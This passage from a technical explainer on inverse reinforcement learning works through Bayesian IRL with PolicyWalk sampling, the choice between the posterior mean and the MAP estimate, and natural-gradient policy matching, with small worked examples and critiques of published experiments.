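The algorithm as printed returns only the last point, but estimating the mean requires recording the walk's position after every step, counting a point again whenever the walk stays there. Early positions depend on the starting point, and successive positions are nearly the same. The experiments in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which used PolicyWalk with a more efficient way of proposing moves in one environment, therefore ran 100 warm-up steps, then 200 to 1,000 further steps, and kept every other one. Choosing δ involves a trade-off because large random jumps lead to many rejections and small ones to closely correlated samples, as Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024) explain in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

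### The fork on a grid of nine rewards

Suppose each of the two rewards at the fork can be −1, 0 or 1, with a uniform prior over the nine combinations. As before, β = 1, left is worth θ₁, right is worth 0.9θ₂, and the expert goes right eight times out of ten.

PolicyWalk might start at (0, 0), where both directions are worth 0 and policy iteration happens to return "left". The next proposal is (0, 1) with probability 1/4. Right is now worth 0.9 and left is still worth 0, so the policy changes to "right". The ten choices have probability 0.00545 under (0, 1) and 0.00098 under (0, 0), a ratio of about 5.6, so the walk accepts the move. It would accept the reverse move only 18% of the time. A proposal to raise θ₂ above 1 falls outside the grid, so the walk stays at (0, 1).

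With only nine points, it is easy to calculate the exact posterior that a long walk would approach:

| | θ₂ = −1 | θ₂ = 0 | θ₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ₁ = −1 | 6.5% | 29.6% | 27.8% |
| θ₁ = 0 | 0.1% | 4.9% | 27.4% |
| θ₁ = 1 | under 0.1% | 0.1% | 3.6% |

The posterior mean is about (−0.60, 0.52). Under this reward, left is worth −0.60 and right 0.47, so the apprentice goes right. The posterior gives a 91% probability that right is better, 5% that the two tie, and 4% that left is better. The walk that proposes only neighbours inside the grid would instead converge to a mean of (−0.56, 0.49).

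Changing the prior affects the reward estimate more than the plan. A Gaussian prior with σ = 1 on the same grid moves the mean to (−0.55, 0.48). An Ising prior with J = −1 and H = 0, which treats the two destinations as neighbours and favours similar rewards for them, moves it to (−0.48, 0.30). The apprentice goes right under both priors.

### Why the apprentice plans for the mean reward

The posterior contains many rewards with different optimal policies, but the apprentice has to follow only one. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the optimal policy for the posterior mean reward has the highest expected value.

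For a fixed policy π, the value of a state s is V^π(s) = w·θ, where w is the row of (I − γP^π)⁻¹ for s. The entries of w are the expected discounted numbers of visits to each state, which do not depend on the rewards. The average of V^π(s) over the posterior is therefore w·E[θ], the value of π under the mean reward. The optimal policy for the mean reward maximises this average in every state. It also minimises the expected policy loss, because the loss in s is V*(s) − V^π(s) and the average of V*(s) does not depend on π.

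Ramachandran and Amir combine the losses of all states into a p-norm and state as a theorem that the policy for the mean reward minimises the expected norm for every p, but their proof works only for p = 1, where the losses add up. Suppose there are two equally probable rewards and two junctions, A and B. The apprentice's choice at B loses 10 if the first reward is the true one. At A, going left loses 4 if the second reward is true, and going right loses 6 if the first is. Left is better under the mean reward, with an expected loss of 2 against 3. For p = 2, going left gives a combined loss of 10 or 4, an average of 7. Going right gives √(6² + 10²) ≈ 11.7 or 0, an average of 5.8, because the loss of 6 adds little to the norm when the loss at B is already 10. For most purposes this does not matter, since the expected value from a known distribution of starting states is a weighted sum.

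The proof also holds in a new environment, where P^π changes but the posterior over rewards does not. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses this result to plan for the mean reward under each set of transition probabilities. At the fork, lengthening the road to the right reduces its value under the mean reward only from 0.47 to 0.42, so the apprentice still goes right. However, the policy that is best on average may be very bad under some plausible rewards. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) plans for the posterior mean but also uses the spread of the posterior to find more cautious policies.

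### How long the random walk takes

The walk eventually approaches the posterior, but the theorem is of little use if this takes too long. Ramachandran and Amir prove that, with a uniform prior and R_max of order 1/N, PolicyWalk comes within an error ε of the posterior in O(N² log(1/ε)) steps. Their proof relies on a result by Applegate and Kannan about densities that are almost log-concave. A density is log-concave if its logarithm never dips below the straight line between two of its points, which rules out separate peaks. Let κ be the largest dip, and let M be the largest change in the log density per unit change in the rewards. The number of steps is then at most of order

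N² R_max² M² e^(2κ) log(1/ε).

For n demonstrations, the proof's reasoning gives κ = 2βnR_max/(1−γ), and M is of order βn/(1−γ). The paper writes N for n, as if there were one demonstration per state. With this substitution, R_max = 1/N, and β and γ fixed, κ does not depend on N, and the other factors give N². With β = 1, the constant e^(2κ) is still about 3,000 for γ = 0.5 and about 2 × 10¹⁷ for γ = 0.9.

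Ramachandran and Amir call R_max = 1/N "not really a restriction", because the learner can multiply the mean reward by a constant afterwards without changing the optimal policy. This rescaling works for planning, but the likelihood depends on the product of β and the rewards. Shrinking the reward range from [−1, 1] to [−1/N, 1/N] therefore preserves the likelihood only if β rises from 1 to N. Then κ = 2N/(1−γ), and the bound grows as N⁴e^(4N/(1−γ)). With ten states and γ = 0.5, the exponential factor exceeds 10³⁴.

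Shrinking the rewards without raising β gives the posterior for a different problem. If the grid values at the fork are −0.1, 0 and 0.1 and β stays at 1, the expert's choices are much weaker evidence for one value over another. Multiplying the resulting mean by ten gives about (−0.19, 0.17) instead of (−0.60, 0.52).

The proof also relies on the formula that treats the Boltzmann denominators as a constant, and this error can severely distort the posterior. Without the denominators, the likelihood at the fork is proportional to exp(2θ₁ + 7.2θ₂), and the posterior mean is about (0.85, 1.00). The expert's two trips to the left raise the estimate of θ₁, but the eight times it did not go left do not lower it. The estimated value of going right is still higher, but only by 0.90 to 0.85. A correct implementation must include the denominators in the ratio in step 5, and later papers on Bayesian IRL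 write them out.

The polynomial bound still holds when the denominators are restored. Two actions in the same state differ in value by at most 2R_max/(1−γ), so the log-likelihood of n choices stays within 2βnR_max/(1−γ) of its value for an indifferent expert. The dip κ is then at most 4βnR_max/(1−γ), which is still a constant when R_max = 1/N and n = N. But by the same calculation, the ratio of posterior to prior stays within constant limits regardless of the number of states. The theorem therefore guarantees fast sampling only where the demonstrations move the posterior a limited amount from the prior.

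*Escaping the Local Minima via Simulated Annealing* (Belloni, Liang and colleagues, 2015) analyses hit-and-run, a walk that takes long steps along random lines. The paper's bound also grows exponentially with the departure from log-concavity. An exponential upper bound does not prove that a walk is slow, and the walk is not slow at the fork, where the posterior is log-concave because the action values are linear in the rewards.

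A walk can explore the posterior slowly when the expert has later choices. Suppose left is known to be worth 0 and right leads to a second state with two exits, whose rewards are θ₂ and θ₃. Right is then worth 0.9 × max(θ₂, θ₃). The expert goes right all ten times, but the recordings stop before it picks an exit. With β = 1, a prior proportional to exp(−|θ₂| − |θ₃|) and a grid of whole numbers, the posterior has one peak at (2, 0) and another at (0, 2). Every path between them crosses the diagonal, where the most probable point, (1, 1), has less than a sixth of the probability of either peak. Vempala calls such a passage a bottleneck, and a walk may spend a long time on one side before crossing to the other. Running several walks from different starting points can reveal the problem if their averages disagree.

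A fine grid also slows the walk. Frieze and Kannan suggest a spacing of order 1/M for log-concave densities. For 100 demonstrations with β = 1 and γ = 0.9, M is about 1,000, so a reward between −1 and 1 has about 2,000 possible values. Where the density is flat, a random walk needs about 2,000², or four million, moves to cross that range in one coordinate. PolicyWalk proposes a change to any given coordinate only once every N steps on average.

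### The experiments of 2007

Ramachandran and Amir compared PolicyWalk with Ng and Russell's method on random MDPs of 10 to 1,000 states, with rewards drawn from a Gaussian. They trained one kind of expert with Q-learning, which estimates action values by trial and error, and stopped training when its policy was reasonably good but not optimal. The other kind maximised its total reward over the next k steps, with k slightly below the problem's horizon.

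Both experts departed from the Boltzmann model. An unfinished Q-learner can make the same mistake every time it visits a state, but under the Boltzmann model each repetition is independent evidence. A k-step planner ignores anything beyond its horizon, so its errors depend on where the rewards are. The sampler's prior was also wrong, since it was uniform and the true rewards were Gaussian. PolicyWalk still had a substantially lower policy loss than Ng and Russell's method with both kinds of expert. This is good evidence that the method tolerates some error in its assumptions, although the paper reports neither β nor the number of samples.

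PolicyWalk's rewards were also much closer to the true ones in Euclidean distance, but that measure favours PolicyWalk because it returns the posterior mean, which minimises the expected squared error and so takes moderate values where the evidence is weak. Ng and Russell's program tends to push rewards to the ends of the allowed range, as it did in the two-room world.

Ramachandran and Amir also checked the posterior itself in a 16-state MDP by comparing its samples with rewards that had led the expert to produce the same trajectory. For two arbitrary states, the two sets of points looked very similar. They used the adventure games to test the choice of prior, and the Ising prior gave a lower reward error than the uniform and Gaussian priors. They built the games by filling dungeons with objects from a common-sense knowledge base, so the result supports the Ising prior where related states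 have similar rewards.

### Posterior mean or most probable reward

*MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2011) argues that the posterior mean can imply a policy that contradicts the demonstrations, because it averages over all rewards, including infinitely many under which the expert's actions would be wrong. Choi and Kim prefer the MAP estimate, the single reward with the highest posterior density. Ramachandran and Amir had rejected that estimate because the posterior usually has several peaks, so one peak summarizes it poorly.

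Choi and Kim's first example is a chain of five states with γ = 0.9. Action a₁ moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and a₂ always returns to the leftmost state, s₁. The true rewards are 0.1 in s₁, 1 in the rightmost state, s₅, and 0 in between, so a₁ is optimal everywhere. The learner receives the three zero rewards and the optimal action in every state, and estimates the other two rewards, which lie between 0 and 1. Each has a normal prior centred on its true value, with variance 1.

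Under the posterior mean, the optimal action in s₁ is a₂, which keeps the agent there forever. With a uniform prior, a₂ is also optimal under the mean in the second state. The MAP estimate gives the expert's policy in both cases. Under the true reward, staying in s₁ is worth only 1.0, while following the expert from there is worth 2.1.

Much of the effect, however, comes from the prior. Solving the Bellman equations for the chain shows that a₁ is optimal everywhere only if the reward in s₁ is at most 0.258 times the reward in s₅. Under a uniform prior, this holds for only 13% of reward pairs. Choi and Kim describe the normal prior as having its mean at the true reward, but restricting it to the range from 0 to 1 moves the mean to about (0.47, 0.54). With those rewards, staying in s₁ is clearly better, so the learner favoured a₂ before seeing any demonstrations, and the demonstrations were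 too weak to change the plan.

This does not contradict Ramachandran and Amir's theorem. They average a policy's value over every reward that remains plausible, whereas Choi and Kim evaluate it under one particular reward. Under the uniform prior, staying in s₁ has an average value of 5.0 and following the expert's policy has an average value of 2.3. If rewards were drawn from that prior, a learner with little evidence would do better on average by staying, but the chain's true reward is one of the minority for which staying is worse.

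The MAP estimate and the posterior mean differ because the mean takes into account how much better one action is than another under each reward, as well as how probable each reward is. Suppose only two rewards are possible at a fork, and they are equally probable at first. Under the first, right is better by 1, and under the second, left is better by 3. The expert is careless, with β = 0.1. After the expert moves right once, the first reward has a posterior probability of 55%. An apprentice using the MAP estimate therefore goes right, with an expected loss of 1.34. An apprentice using the mean reward goes left, even though the expert went right, with an expected loss of 0.55. If the expert keeps going right, the apprentice using the mean also goes right from the sixth demonstration onwards.

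An apprentice that must perform well under an uncertain reward should therefore plan for the posterior mean, provided that the prior and β are credible. The case for the MAP estimate is stronger if the aim is to reproduce the expert's behaviour, or if the prior is only a convenience. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) repeats Choi and Kim's objection but does not mention the theorem.

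Choi and Kim's second example is a car race with 3,150 states and five reward weights: one for reaching a goal, one for leaving the track, and three for zero, low and high speed on the track. Steering succeeds 90% of the time at low speed and 60% at high speed. The prior for the goal weight is a normal distribution centred on 1, and those for the others are centred on 0. They tested a slow expert and a fast one, with ten sets of five trajectories. Both estimates led to the slow expert's policy. For the fast expert, they differed:

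| | Goal weight | High-speed weight | Steps to goal | Steps at high speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert | 1.00 | 0.10 | 20.4 | 12.4 |
| MAP estimate | 1.00 | 0.29 | 24.8 | 16.0 |
| Posterior mean | 0.96 | 0.32 | 33.0 | 22.2 |

The MAP policy is much closer to the expert's than the mean's policy is, and the differences in the table's last two columns are statistically significant. But the two estimates have almost the same weights, and both make high speed about three times as attractive as it really is. Choi and Kim attribute the mean's longer runs at high speed to its slightly higher ratio of the high-speed weight to the goal weight. A small difference in the reward evidently changed the optimal policy a good deal. The theorem can't be used to predict the result for a single hand-picked expert, and it concerns value under the true reward, while the table counts steps.

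Choi and Kim's gridworld tests are harder to reconcile with the theorem, because MAP also had the lower policy loss when they drew the true weights from the learner's Gaussian prior. With the correct prior, an exact posterior mean should do at least as well as MAP on average if the likelihood is also correct. Either the sampler had not converged or the Boltzmann likelihood did not fit the expert, which acted optimally.

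MAP also has difficulties. On the nine-point grid at the fork, it selects (−1, 0), which has a probability of 29.6%, although (−1, 1) and (0, 1) are nearly as probable. If the rewards can take any value between −1 and 1 and the prior is uniform, every point on the line from (−1, 0.43) to (−0.49, 1) is equally probable, so MAP has no unique answer. In larger problems, Choi and Kim search for the posterior's peak by gradient ascent, which may stop at a local maximum. Their method still has to plan for new rewards, but it stores each optimal policy together with the region of rewards for which it remains optimal. Reusing these results made the search 1.5 to 4.2 times as fast.

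## Matching the expert's policy by natural gradient

Policy matching, which Neu and Szepesvári published in 2007, is a predecessor of the gradient ascent that Choi and Kim used in 2011. It searches for a single set of reward weights whose Boltzmann policy chooses each action about as often as the expert did. It uses no prior and gives no distribution over rewards.

The learner first turns the demonstrations into two sets of frequencies. The share of recorded steps that the expert spent in state s is μ̂(s), and the share of its visits to s on which it chose action a is π̂(a|s). The loss is

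J(θ) = Σₛ μ̂(s) Σₐ [π_θ(a|s) − π̂(a|s)]²,

where π_θ is the Boltzmann policy for the optimal action values Q* under the weights θ. States that the expert never visited have weight zero. The visit weights make every recorded decision count equally. Up to a constant, J is the average squared error in predicting single decisions, with 1 for the action the expert took and 0 for the others.

Let p be the probability of going right at the fork. The expert went right eight times out of ten, and the errors for left and right are equal in size, so J = 2(p − 0.8)². The second state has only one action and contributes no error, so the calculation below counts only decisions at the fork. In their later paper on training parsers, Neu and Szepesvári put a factor of ½ in front of the loss, which has the same effect as halving the step size.

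The weights change the reward, and planning turns the reward into a policy. Each iteration has four steps:

1. Plan for the current weights to get Q* and the Boltzmann policy.
2. Calculate how much each action value changes with each weight.
3. Convert these changes into changes in the action probabilities, and then into the gradient of the loss.
4. Correct the gradient for the policy's sensitivity to the weights, and move the weights downhill.

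When the iterations end, the apprentice follows the optimal policy for the final weights.

### From the loss to the reward weights

The loss depends on the policy, the policy on Q*, and Q* on the weights, so the chain rule gives the gradient in three stages. The first is

∂J/∂θₖ = 2 Σₛ μ̂(s) Σₐ [π_θ(a|s) − π̂(a|s)] ∂π_θ(a|s)/∂θₖ.

Differentiating the Boltzmann formula gives the second:

∂π_θ(a|s)/∂θₖ = β π_θ(a|s) [∂Q*(s,a)/∂θₖ − Σ_b π_θ(b|s) ∂Q*(s,b)/∂θₖ].

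Raising a weight makes an action more likely if it raises that action's value by more than the average increase across the actions in the same state. If it raises all their values equally, the action probabilities don't change.

The third stage, the derivative of Q*, is harder because the Bellman optimality equation contains a maximum. At the fork where the road to the right leads to two exits, Q*(right) = 0.9 × max(θ₂, θ₃). With θ₃ fixed at 1, raising θ₂ doesn't change Q*(right) until θ₂ reaches 1, after which Q*(right) rises by 0.9 for each unit of θ₂. The graph therefore has a kink at θ₂ = 1, where the derivative doesn't exist.

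Choi and Kim proved that Q* is convex in the reward and differentiable almost everywhere, so kinks should rarely affect a gradient method. When the reward is linear in θ, the action values of any fixed policy are also linear in θ. Q* is the highest of these values over finitely many deterministic policies, so its graph consists of flat pieces that meet along creases. With two weights, the creases lie over lines in the plane, which have no area, so a randomly chosen θ will almost certainly not fall on one.

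Neu and Szepesvári had already proved that Q* is differentiable in θ almost everywhere, even when the rewards are not linear in θ. Suppose that no reward changes by more than R per unit change in θ. If a guess at Q* changes by at most L per unit, one sweep of value iteration produces a guess that changes by at most R + γL. Starting from a guess of zero, successive sweeps give bounds of R, R + γR, R + γR + γ²R and so on, which approach R/(1−γ). Q* therefore changes by at most R/(1−γ) per unit change in θ, so by Rademacher's theorem it has a derivative except on a set of measure zero.

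Away from a crease, a small change in θ leaves the greedy policy greedy. The learner can therefore hold that policy fixed while differentiating, which gives a linear equation of the Bellman kind:

∂Q*(s,a)/∂θₖ = ∂r_θ(s,a)/∂θₖ + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) Σ_b π(b|s′) ∂Q*(s′,b)/∂θₖ,

where π is any policy that is greedy for Q*. For a linear reward, ∂r_θ/∂θₖ is the feature φₖ. The solution is the expected discounted total of that feature if the agent takes action a and then follows π. In other words, the learner evaluates π once for each weight, with a feature in place of the reward. At the original fork, the feature for the right-hand destination is 0 at the start and 1 in the next state, so the derivative of Q*(right) with respect to θ₂ is 0.9.

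The learner can solve the equation by repeated substitution or by inverting I − γP^π once for all the features. Ratia, Montesano and Martinez-Cantin (2012) compared the two in *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. On a sailing task, 100 iterations of policy matching took 376 seconds with substitution and 48 seconds with inversion. Away from the creases, the policy's dependence on the reward has no effect, so the two methods should give the same derivative. The paper describes inversion as an approximation because it ignores that dependence.

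Creases do matter at the zero reward, an obvious starting point. Every policy is optimal there, so the greedy policy depends on how the planner breaks ties. The fork with two exits is again an example, with left worth 0 and the choice of exit unrecorded. If the tie-break favours the first exit, the derivative is 0.9 for θ₂ and 0 for θ₃, so the learner raises θ₂ until the policy matches and never changes θ₃. With the opposite tie-break, it raises only θ₃. Both rewards fit the demonstrations perfectly, and the planner's tie-break alone determines which one the learner finds.

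### Measuring a step by the change in the policy

A plain gradient step moves the weights in the direction that reduces the loss fastest per unit of distance in weight space. That distance depends on the features' units, which are arbitrary. If a feature's units change from metres to kilometres, its weight must become a thousand times larger to describe the same reward, but the gradient with respect to that weight becomes a thousand times smaller. A step size that was reasonable in metres therefore gives steps that are far too short in kilometres.

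The natural gradient, which Shun-ichi Amari introduced in 1998, measures the distance by the change in the model's output. In policy matching the output is the policy. Let h′ be the matrix of derivatives ∂π_θ(a|s)/∂θₖ, with one row for each state-action pair and one column for each weight. A small change Δ in the weights changes the policy by h′Δ, and the squared length of that change is

Δᵀh′ᵀh′Δ = ΔᵀGΔ, where G = h′ᵀh′.

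Among small steps Δ that change the policy by the same amount, the one that reduces the loss J most satisfies GΔ = −c∇J for some c > 0. If G has an inverse, the update is θ ← θ − αG⁻¹∇J, where α is the step size. G has one row and one column per weight, so a problem with 400 state-action pairs and five weights requires inverting only a 5-by-5 matrix.

Suppose we replace the weights θ with new weights η, where θ = Aη for an invertible matrix A. The gradient becomes Aᵀ∇J and the metric becomes AᵀGA. The natural gradient step in η is −αA⁻¹G⁻¹∇J, and multiplying it by A gives the original step in θ, −αG⁻¹∇J. A plain gradient step in η, converted to θ in the same way, is −αAAᵀ∇J, which can differ from the original plain step −α∇J in both length and direction.

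G often has no inverse, because some changes in the weights do not affect the policy. Neu and Szepesvári call G a pseudo-metric because it can assign zero distance to two different sets of weights. They replace G⁻¹ with the Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse G†, which gives the shortest step that satisfies the equation. *On the Locality of the Natural Gradient for Deep Learning* (2020) treats this as one possible extension of the ordinary inverse.

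"Shortest" again refers to distance in weight space, so the result again depends on the units of the weights. In *Invariance Properties of the Natural Gradient in Overparametrised Systems*, van Oostrum, Müller and Ay (2022) worked out how much invariance remains. In their example, the output depends only on the sum of two weights. With the original weights, the natural gradient is (3, 3). If they first rescale one weight by a factor of two, the natural gradient becomes (4.8, 1.2) when converted back. Both vectors change the sum by 6, so they change the output by the same amount but lead to different weights.

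They also point out that the invariance generally holds only for infinitesimal steps. Linear changes of the features in policy matching are an exception. If a change in the weights does not affect the Boltzmann policy, the reward it adds must give all policies the same value from any given state. Adding such a reward changes all the action values in a state by the same amount, whatever the other weights are. The unwanted part of the step therefore never affects the policy, however long the step is.

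G is open to question because it counts changes in the policy equally in all states, including those the expert never visited, while the loss counts states by how often the expert visited them. A weight with a large effect in unvisited states therefore gets a shorter step, even though the demonstrations contain no evidence about those states. Neu and Szepesvári note that other measures of distance would also work.

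### One step at the fork

Start from θ = (0, 0) with β = 1, where p = 0.5. The probability of going right changes by −0.25 per unit of θ₁ and by 0.225 per unit of θ₂, and the probability of going left changes by the opposite amounts. The derivative of the loss with respect to p is 4(0.5 − 0.8) = −1.2, so

∇J = −1.2 × (−0.25, 0.225) = (0.30, −0.27).

A plain gradient step of size 0.5 moves the weights to (−0.15, 0.135). The difference in value, d = 0.9θ₂ − θ₁, is then 0.27, and p rises from 0.50 to 0.57.

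For the natural gradient, the metric is

G = [ 0.125, −0.1125 ; −0.1125, 0.10125 ],

with the semicolon separating the rows. The second row is −0.9 times the first, so G has rank one and no inverse. Moving the weights along (0.9, 1) leaves both probabilities unchanged, which is the same ambiguity that made the likelihood constant along a line. The pseudo-inverse gives G†∇J = (1.33, −1.19). A step of size 0.5 moves the weights to (−0.66, 0.60), where d = 1.2 and p = 0.77.

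The natural gradient step lands close to the target because it solves a linearised version of the problem. At the starting point p changes by 0.25 per unit of d, so by this approximation d = 1.2 closes the gap of 0.3. The actual curve flattens as p rises, which leaves p slightly short of 0.8. A second step takes p to 0.799. The plain gradient with the same step size needs thirteen steps to reach 0.77. For a squared loss, solving the linearised problem at each step is the Gauss–Newton method, a standard way of fitting curves. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) calls natural gradient and generalised Gauss–Newton methods essentially equivalent.

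This comparison overstates the natural gradient's advantage, because both methods move in the same direction here and differ only in how far. A plain gradient with a step size of 2.2 would also have reached 0.77 in one step. But the user would have to find that step size by trial and error, and in a problem with several states the two methods usually also move in different directions.

### Rescaling a feature

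Suppose the learner records the feature of the right-hand destination as 10 instead of 1, so the reward there is 10θ₂. The plain gradient becomes (0.3, −2.7), and a step of size 0.5 takes d to 12.3. The policy now goes right almost every time, and the gradient nearly vanishes because it contains the factor p(1 − p). Returning to 0.8 would take about 6,700 more steps. The natural gradient step still reaches 0.77.

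| Feature at the right-hand destination | p after one plain step | p after one natural step | Final rewards with the natural gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.77 | (−1.38, 0.01) |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.77 | (−0.77, 0.69) |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.77 | (−0.02, 1.52) |

The last column gives the rewards of the two destinations, left first, once p has reached 0.8. The rewards depend on the scale of the features even though the policy does not. The pseudo-inverse moves the weights toward the point on the line of solutions closest to where they started, and rescaling a feature changes which point that is. If a third road with a known reward of 0 opens at the fork, the predicted probability that the expert takes it is 44%, 30% or 17%, depending on which of the three pairs of rewards is used. Policy matching is therefore invariant to feature scale for apprenticeship learning in the original environment,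 but not for recovering the reward.

### When the natural gradient overshoots

Neu and Szepesvári say the natural gradient tends to reduce the problem of plateaus, the flat regions where plain gradient descent slows down. At the fork, the method divides the plain gradient by p(1 − p), the factor that makes that gradient small. If the policy is nearly deterministic, this division can make the step far too long.

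At the starting weights (2, 0), the policy goes right only 12% of the time and d is −2. Natural gradient steps of size 0.5 take d to 4.5, then to −12.6, then beyond 200,000. With a step size of 0.05, the method converges. The plain gradient with a step size of 0.5 also converges from the same point, though slowly. Van Oostrum and colleagues note that natural gradient methods for neural networks often add damping, which keeps the matrix away from zero.

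A deterministic expert causes a milder problem. If the expert had gone right all ten times, the first natural gradient step of size 0.5 from (0, 0) would raise d by 2, and each later step would raise it by a little more than 1, so d would grow without limit. The two actions would be ranked correctly from the first step, so the optimal policy for the weights would be unaffected, but the size of the weights would reflect only the number of iterations.

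### Why matching features depends on their scale

Neu and Szepesvári developed policy matching in response to a weakness they saw in Abbeel and Ng's method. That method's guarantee depends on a distance ε between the feature expectations of the apprentice and the expert. Neu and Szepesvári objected that ε has no fixed meaning unless the features have the right scale.

Suppose the true reward gives a weight of 0.71 to each of two features. The expert's feature expectations are (0, 1) and the apprentice's are (−0.1, 1), so the distance between them is 0.1. The expert earns 0.71 and the apprentice 0.64, or 90% as much. Now suppose the learner recorded the first feature in units a hundred times too large, so the recorded shortfall of 0.1 is really 10. The recorded distance is still 0.1, but the apprentice earns 0.71 × (1 − 10), or about −6.4. Neu and Szepesvári show in general that the ratio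 of the apprentice's performance to the expert's can fall without limit as the difference in scale grows.

The guarantee is still correct, but it requires a true weight vector of length 1 or less, and in the recorded units the first weight is 71. A designer who knew this could demand a match 71 times as close, although Abbeel and Ng's bound on the number of rounds would then grow about 5,000-fold. An exact match of the feature expectations would be safe on any scale. The objection therefore applies to designers who have only approximate matches and do not know how large the true weights might be. This is common, because the method is supposed to find those weights.

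The policy-matching loss compares probabilities, which have no units. In their paper on parsers, Neu and Szepesvári extend the objection to every method they compare except policy matching and maximum entropy. With a loss that has no units, changing a feature's units does not change what counts as a good solution, but a plain gradient may still fail to find one in a reasonable time, as it did at the fork with the feature recorded as 10.

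### The grid experiments of 2007

Neu and Szepesvári compared the natural gradient with plain gradient descent, RPROP and the "max margin" version of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm on 10-by-10 grids. There were four actions, each of which succeeded 70% of the time. The reward was a linear combination of five essentially random features, with weights drawn from between −1 and 1. The learner was usually given ten trajectories of 100 steps from an optimal policy.

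RPROP adapts a separate step size for each weight, using only the sign of the gradient. It lengthens the step while the sign stays the same and shortens it when the sign flips. It therefore ignores the size of the gradient, which changes when a single feature is rescaled.

Each gradient method ran for 100 iterations, with a learning rate tuned by hand. For max margin, Neu and Szepesvári reported the best policy from the first 100 iterations, which gave that method an advantage. They measured the squared error between the expert's policy and the optimal policy for the learned reward, weighted by how often the expert visited each state.

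They repeated the test with two kinds of altered features. In the first, they multiplied the features by a random matrix with entries between 0 and 1, so the new features could still express the true reward. In the second, they added random noise of up to half of each feature's maximum, so in general no choice of weights could reproduce the true reward. The table gives mean errors, with deviations in brackets.

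| Method | Original features | Transformed features | Perturbed features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural gradient | 0.0051 (0.0010) | 0 (0) | 0.0163 (0.0165) |
| Plain gradient | 0.0011 (0.0068) | 0.0256 (0.0237) | 0.1377 (0.3428) |
| RPROP | 0.0130 (0.0134) | 0.0110 (0.0076) | 0.0197 (0.0179) |
| Max margin | 0.0473 (0.1476) | 0.0702 (0.0228) | 0.2473 (0.3007) |

If both policies are deterministic, a wrong action in a state adds twice that state's visit frequency to the error, so half the error is the share of the expert's time spent in states where the apprentice would act differently. With perturbed features, that share is about 0.8% for the natural gradient, 7% for the plain gradient and 12% for max margin.

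With the original features, the plain gradient had the lowest mean error. It also did best with small amounts of data, and the natural gradient overtook it only as the number of demonstrations grew. The natural gradient therefore helps little when the features are well scaled and the step size is already tuned.

The transformed features directly test invariance. Each new feature is a positive mixture of all the old ones, so the new features resemble one another, and a plain gradient makes slow progress in the directions that distinguish them. After 100 iterations, the plain gradient's error was more than twenty times as high as with the original features, although it eventually found good solutions. The natural gradient and RPROP were hardly affected.

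The natural gradient's zero error with the transformed features is odd. The method is invariant to the transformation, so with the same starting policy, data and step size, its error should have stayed at 0.0051. The improvement must come from something other than the transformation, such as different samples or tuning, or a mistake in the table.

The methods differed most on the perturbed features, but the plain gradient's deviation of 0.34 is two and a half times its mean error. Since the error cannot be negative, a few very bad runs probably raised much of that mean. RPROP's error of 0.020 is practically the same as the natural gradient's 0.016, given deviations of about 0.017 for both. Much of the robustness therefore comes from choosing step sizes well, which RPROP does without computing G.

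Neu and Szepesvári also tried combining RPROP with the natural gradient for policy matching, an approach that *Rprop Using the Natural Gradient* (Igel, Toussaint and Weishui, 2005) had studied for training neural networks. To their surprise, the combination did much worse than either method alone. One possible reason is that RPROP keeps only the signs of the natural gradient's components and discards their relative sizes, which the natural gradient is meant to correct.

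Five weights is also a small number. Choi and Kim later found that the natural gradient performed far worse than the plain gradient in grids with 36 or more weights.

### The sailing task

The second test used a sailing problem by Robert Vanderbei, in which a boat must reach a goal as quickly as possible while the wind changes at random. The state includes the boat's situation and the wind direction, and each of the eight actions is to sail to a neighbouring waypoint. Six features describe the angle to the wind and the delay from changing tack. The true weights were −1, −2, −3 and −4 for increasingly unfavourable angles, −100,000 for sailing straight into the wind and −3 for the delay.

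Neu and Szepesvári ran the natural gradient and max margin methods for 1,000 iterations on a 4-by-4 lake and averaged the results over five runs. The policy learned with the natural gradient differed from the expert's in a significantly smaller share of states than the policy learned with max margin. They did not plot plain gradient descent or RPROP for this task, so the result supports policy matching over feature matching but does not show how much the natural gradient contributed.

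Counting disagreements also treats all mistakes alike, although the penalty for one wrong action in this problem can be 25,000 times as large as for another. When Ratia and colleagues ran policy matching on the sailing task with 5,120 expert trajectories, the learned policy agreed with the expert in 91% of states, but its average total reward was −1,630, compared with −11.76 for the expert. They attribute most of the loss to a small number of moves against the wind. Each such move carries a penalty of 100,000, so one in about sixty voyages would be enough to explain the loss.

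The loss function has the same weakness. It weights a state by how often the expert visited it, and a competent expert rarely visits the states where mistakes do the most harm. In a visited state, giving 10% probability to a disastrous action increases the loss by no more than giving 10% to a harmless one. The planning step compensates for this only if the learned reward for the disaster is low enough.

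### Limits that the authors identified

The main practical obstacle is that every iteration requires planning from scratch. Neu and Szepesvári suggest running two incremental procedures in parallel, one to update the action values and one to change the weights slowly. Their bound on the rate of change of Q* supports this idea, because a small change in the weights cannot make the current action values badly wrong. With γ = 0.99, however, the bound allows action values to change a hundred times as fast as rewards.

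They also assume that the learner observes the state. Sufficiently informative features could replace the state, but the method fails if they omit something that the expert responds to. For large state spaces, the learner would have to approximate the action values, and they leave open whether the method would still work. They expect the method to extend to infinite state spaces, with some technical difficulties. They also propose replacing the fixed list of weights with a more flexible form of reward.

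In the later paper, Neu and Szepesvári expect the loss to work better when the expert's behaviour contains little noise. They also state that the problem is convex only if the expert is deterministic and visits every state, in which case an equivalent quadratic program exists. Otherwise, a gradient method may stop at a local minimum.

The Boltzmann version of the loss is not convex even in that special case. If the expert always goes right at the fork, the loss is 2(1 − p)². As a function of d, this loss is concave when p is below one third and almost flat as p approaches zero. Plain gradient descent that starts near p = 0 therefore makes little progress at first, and natural gradient descent needs a short enough step to avoid overshooting.

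## Maximising the likelihood of the demonstrations

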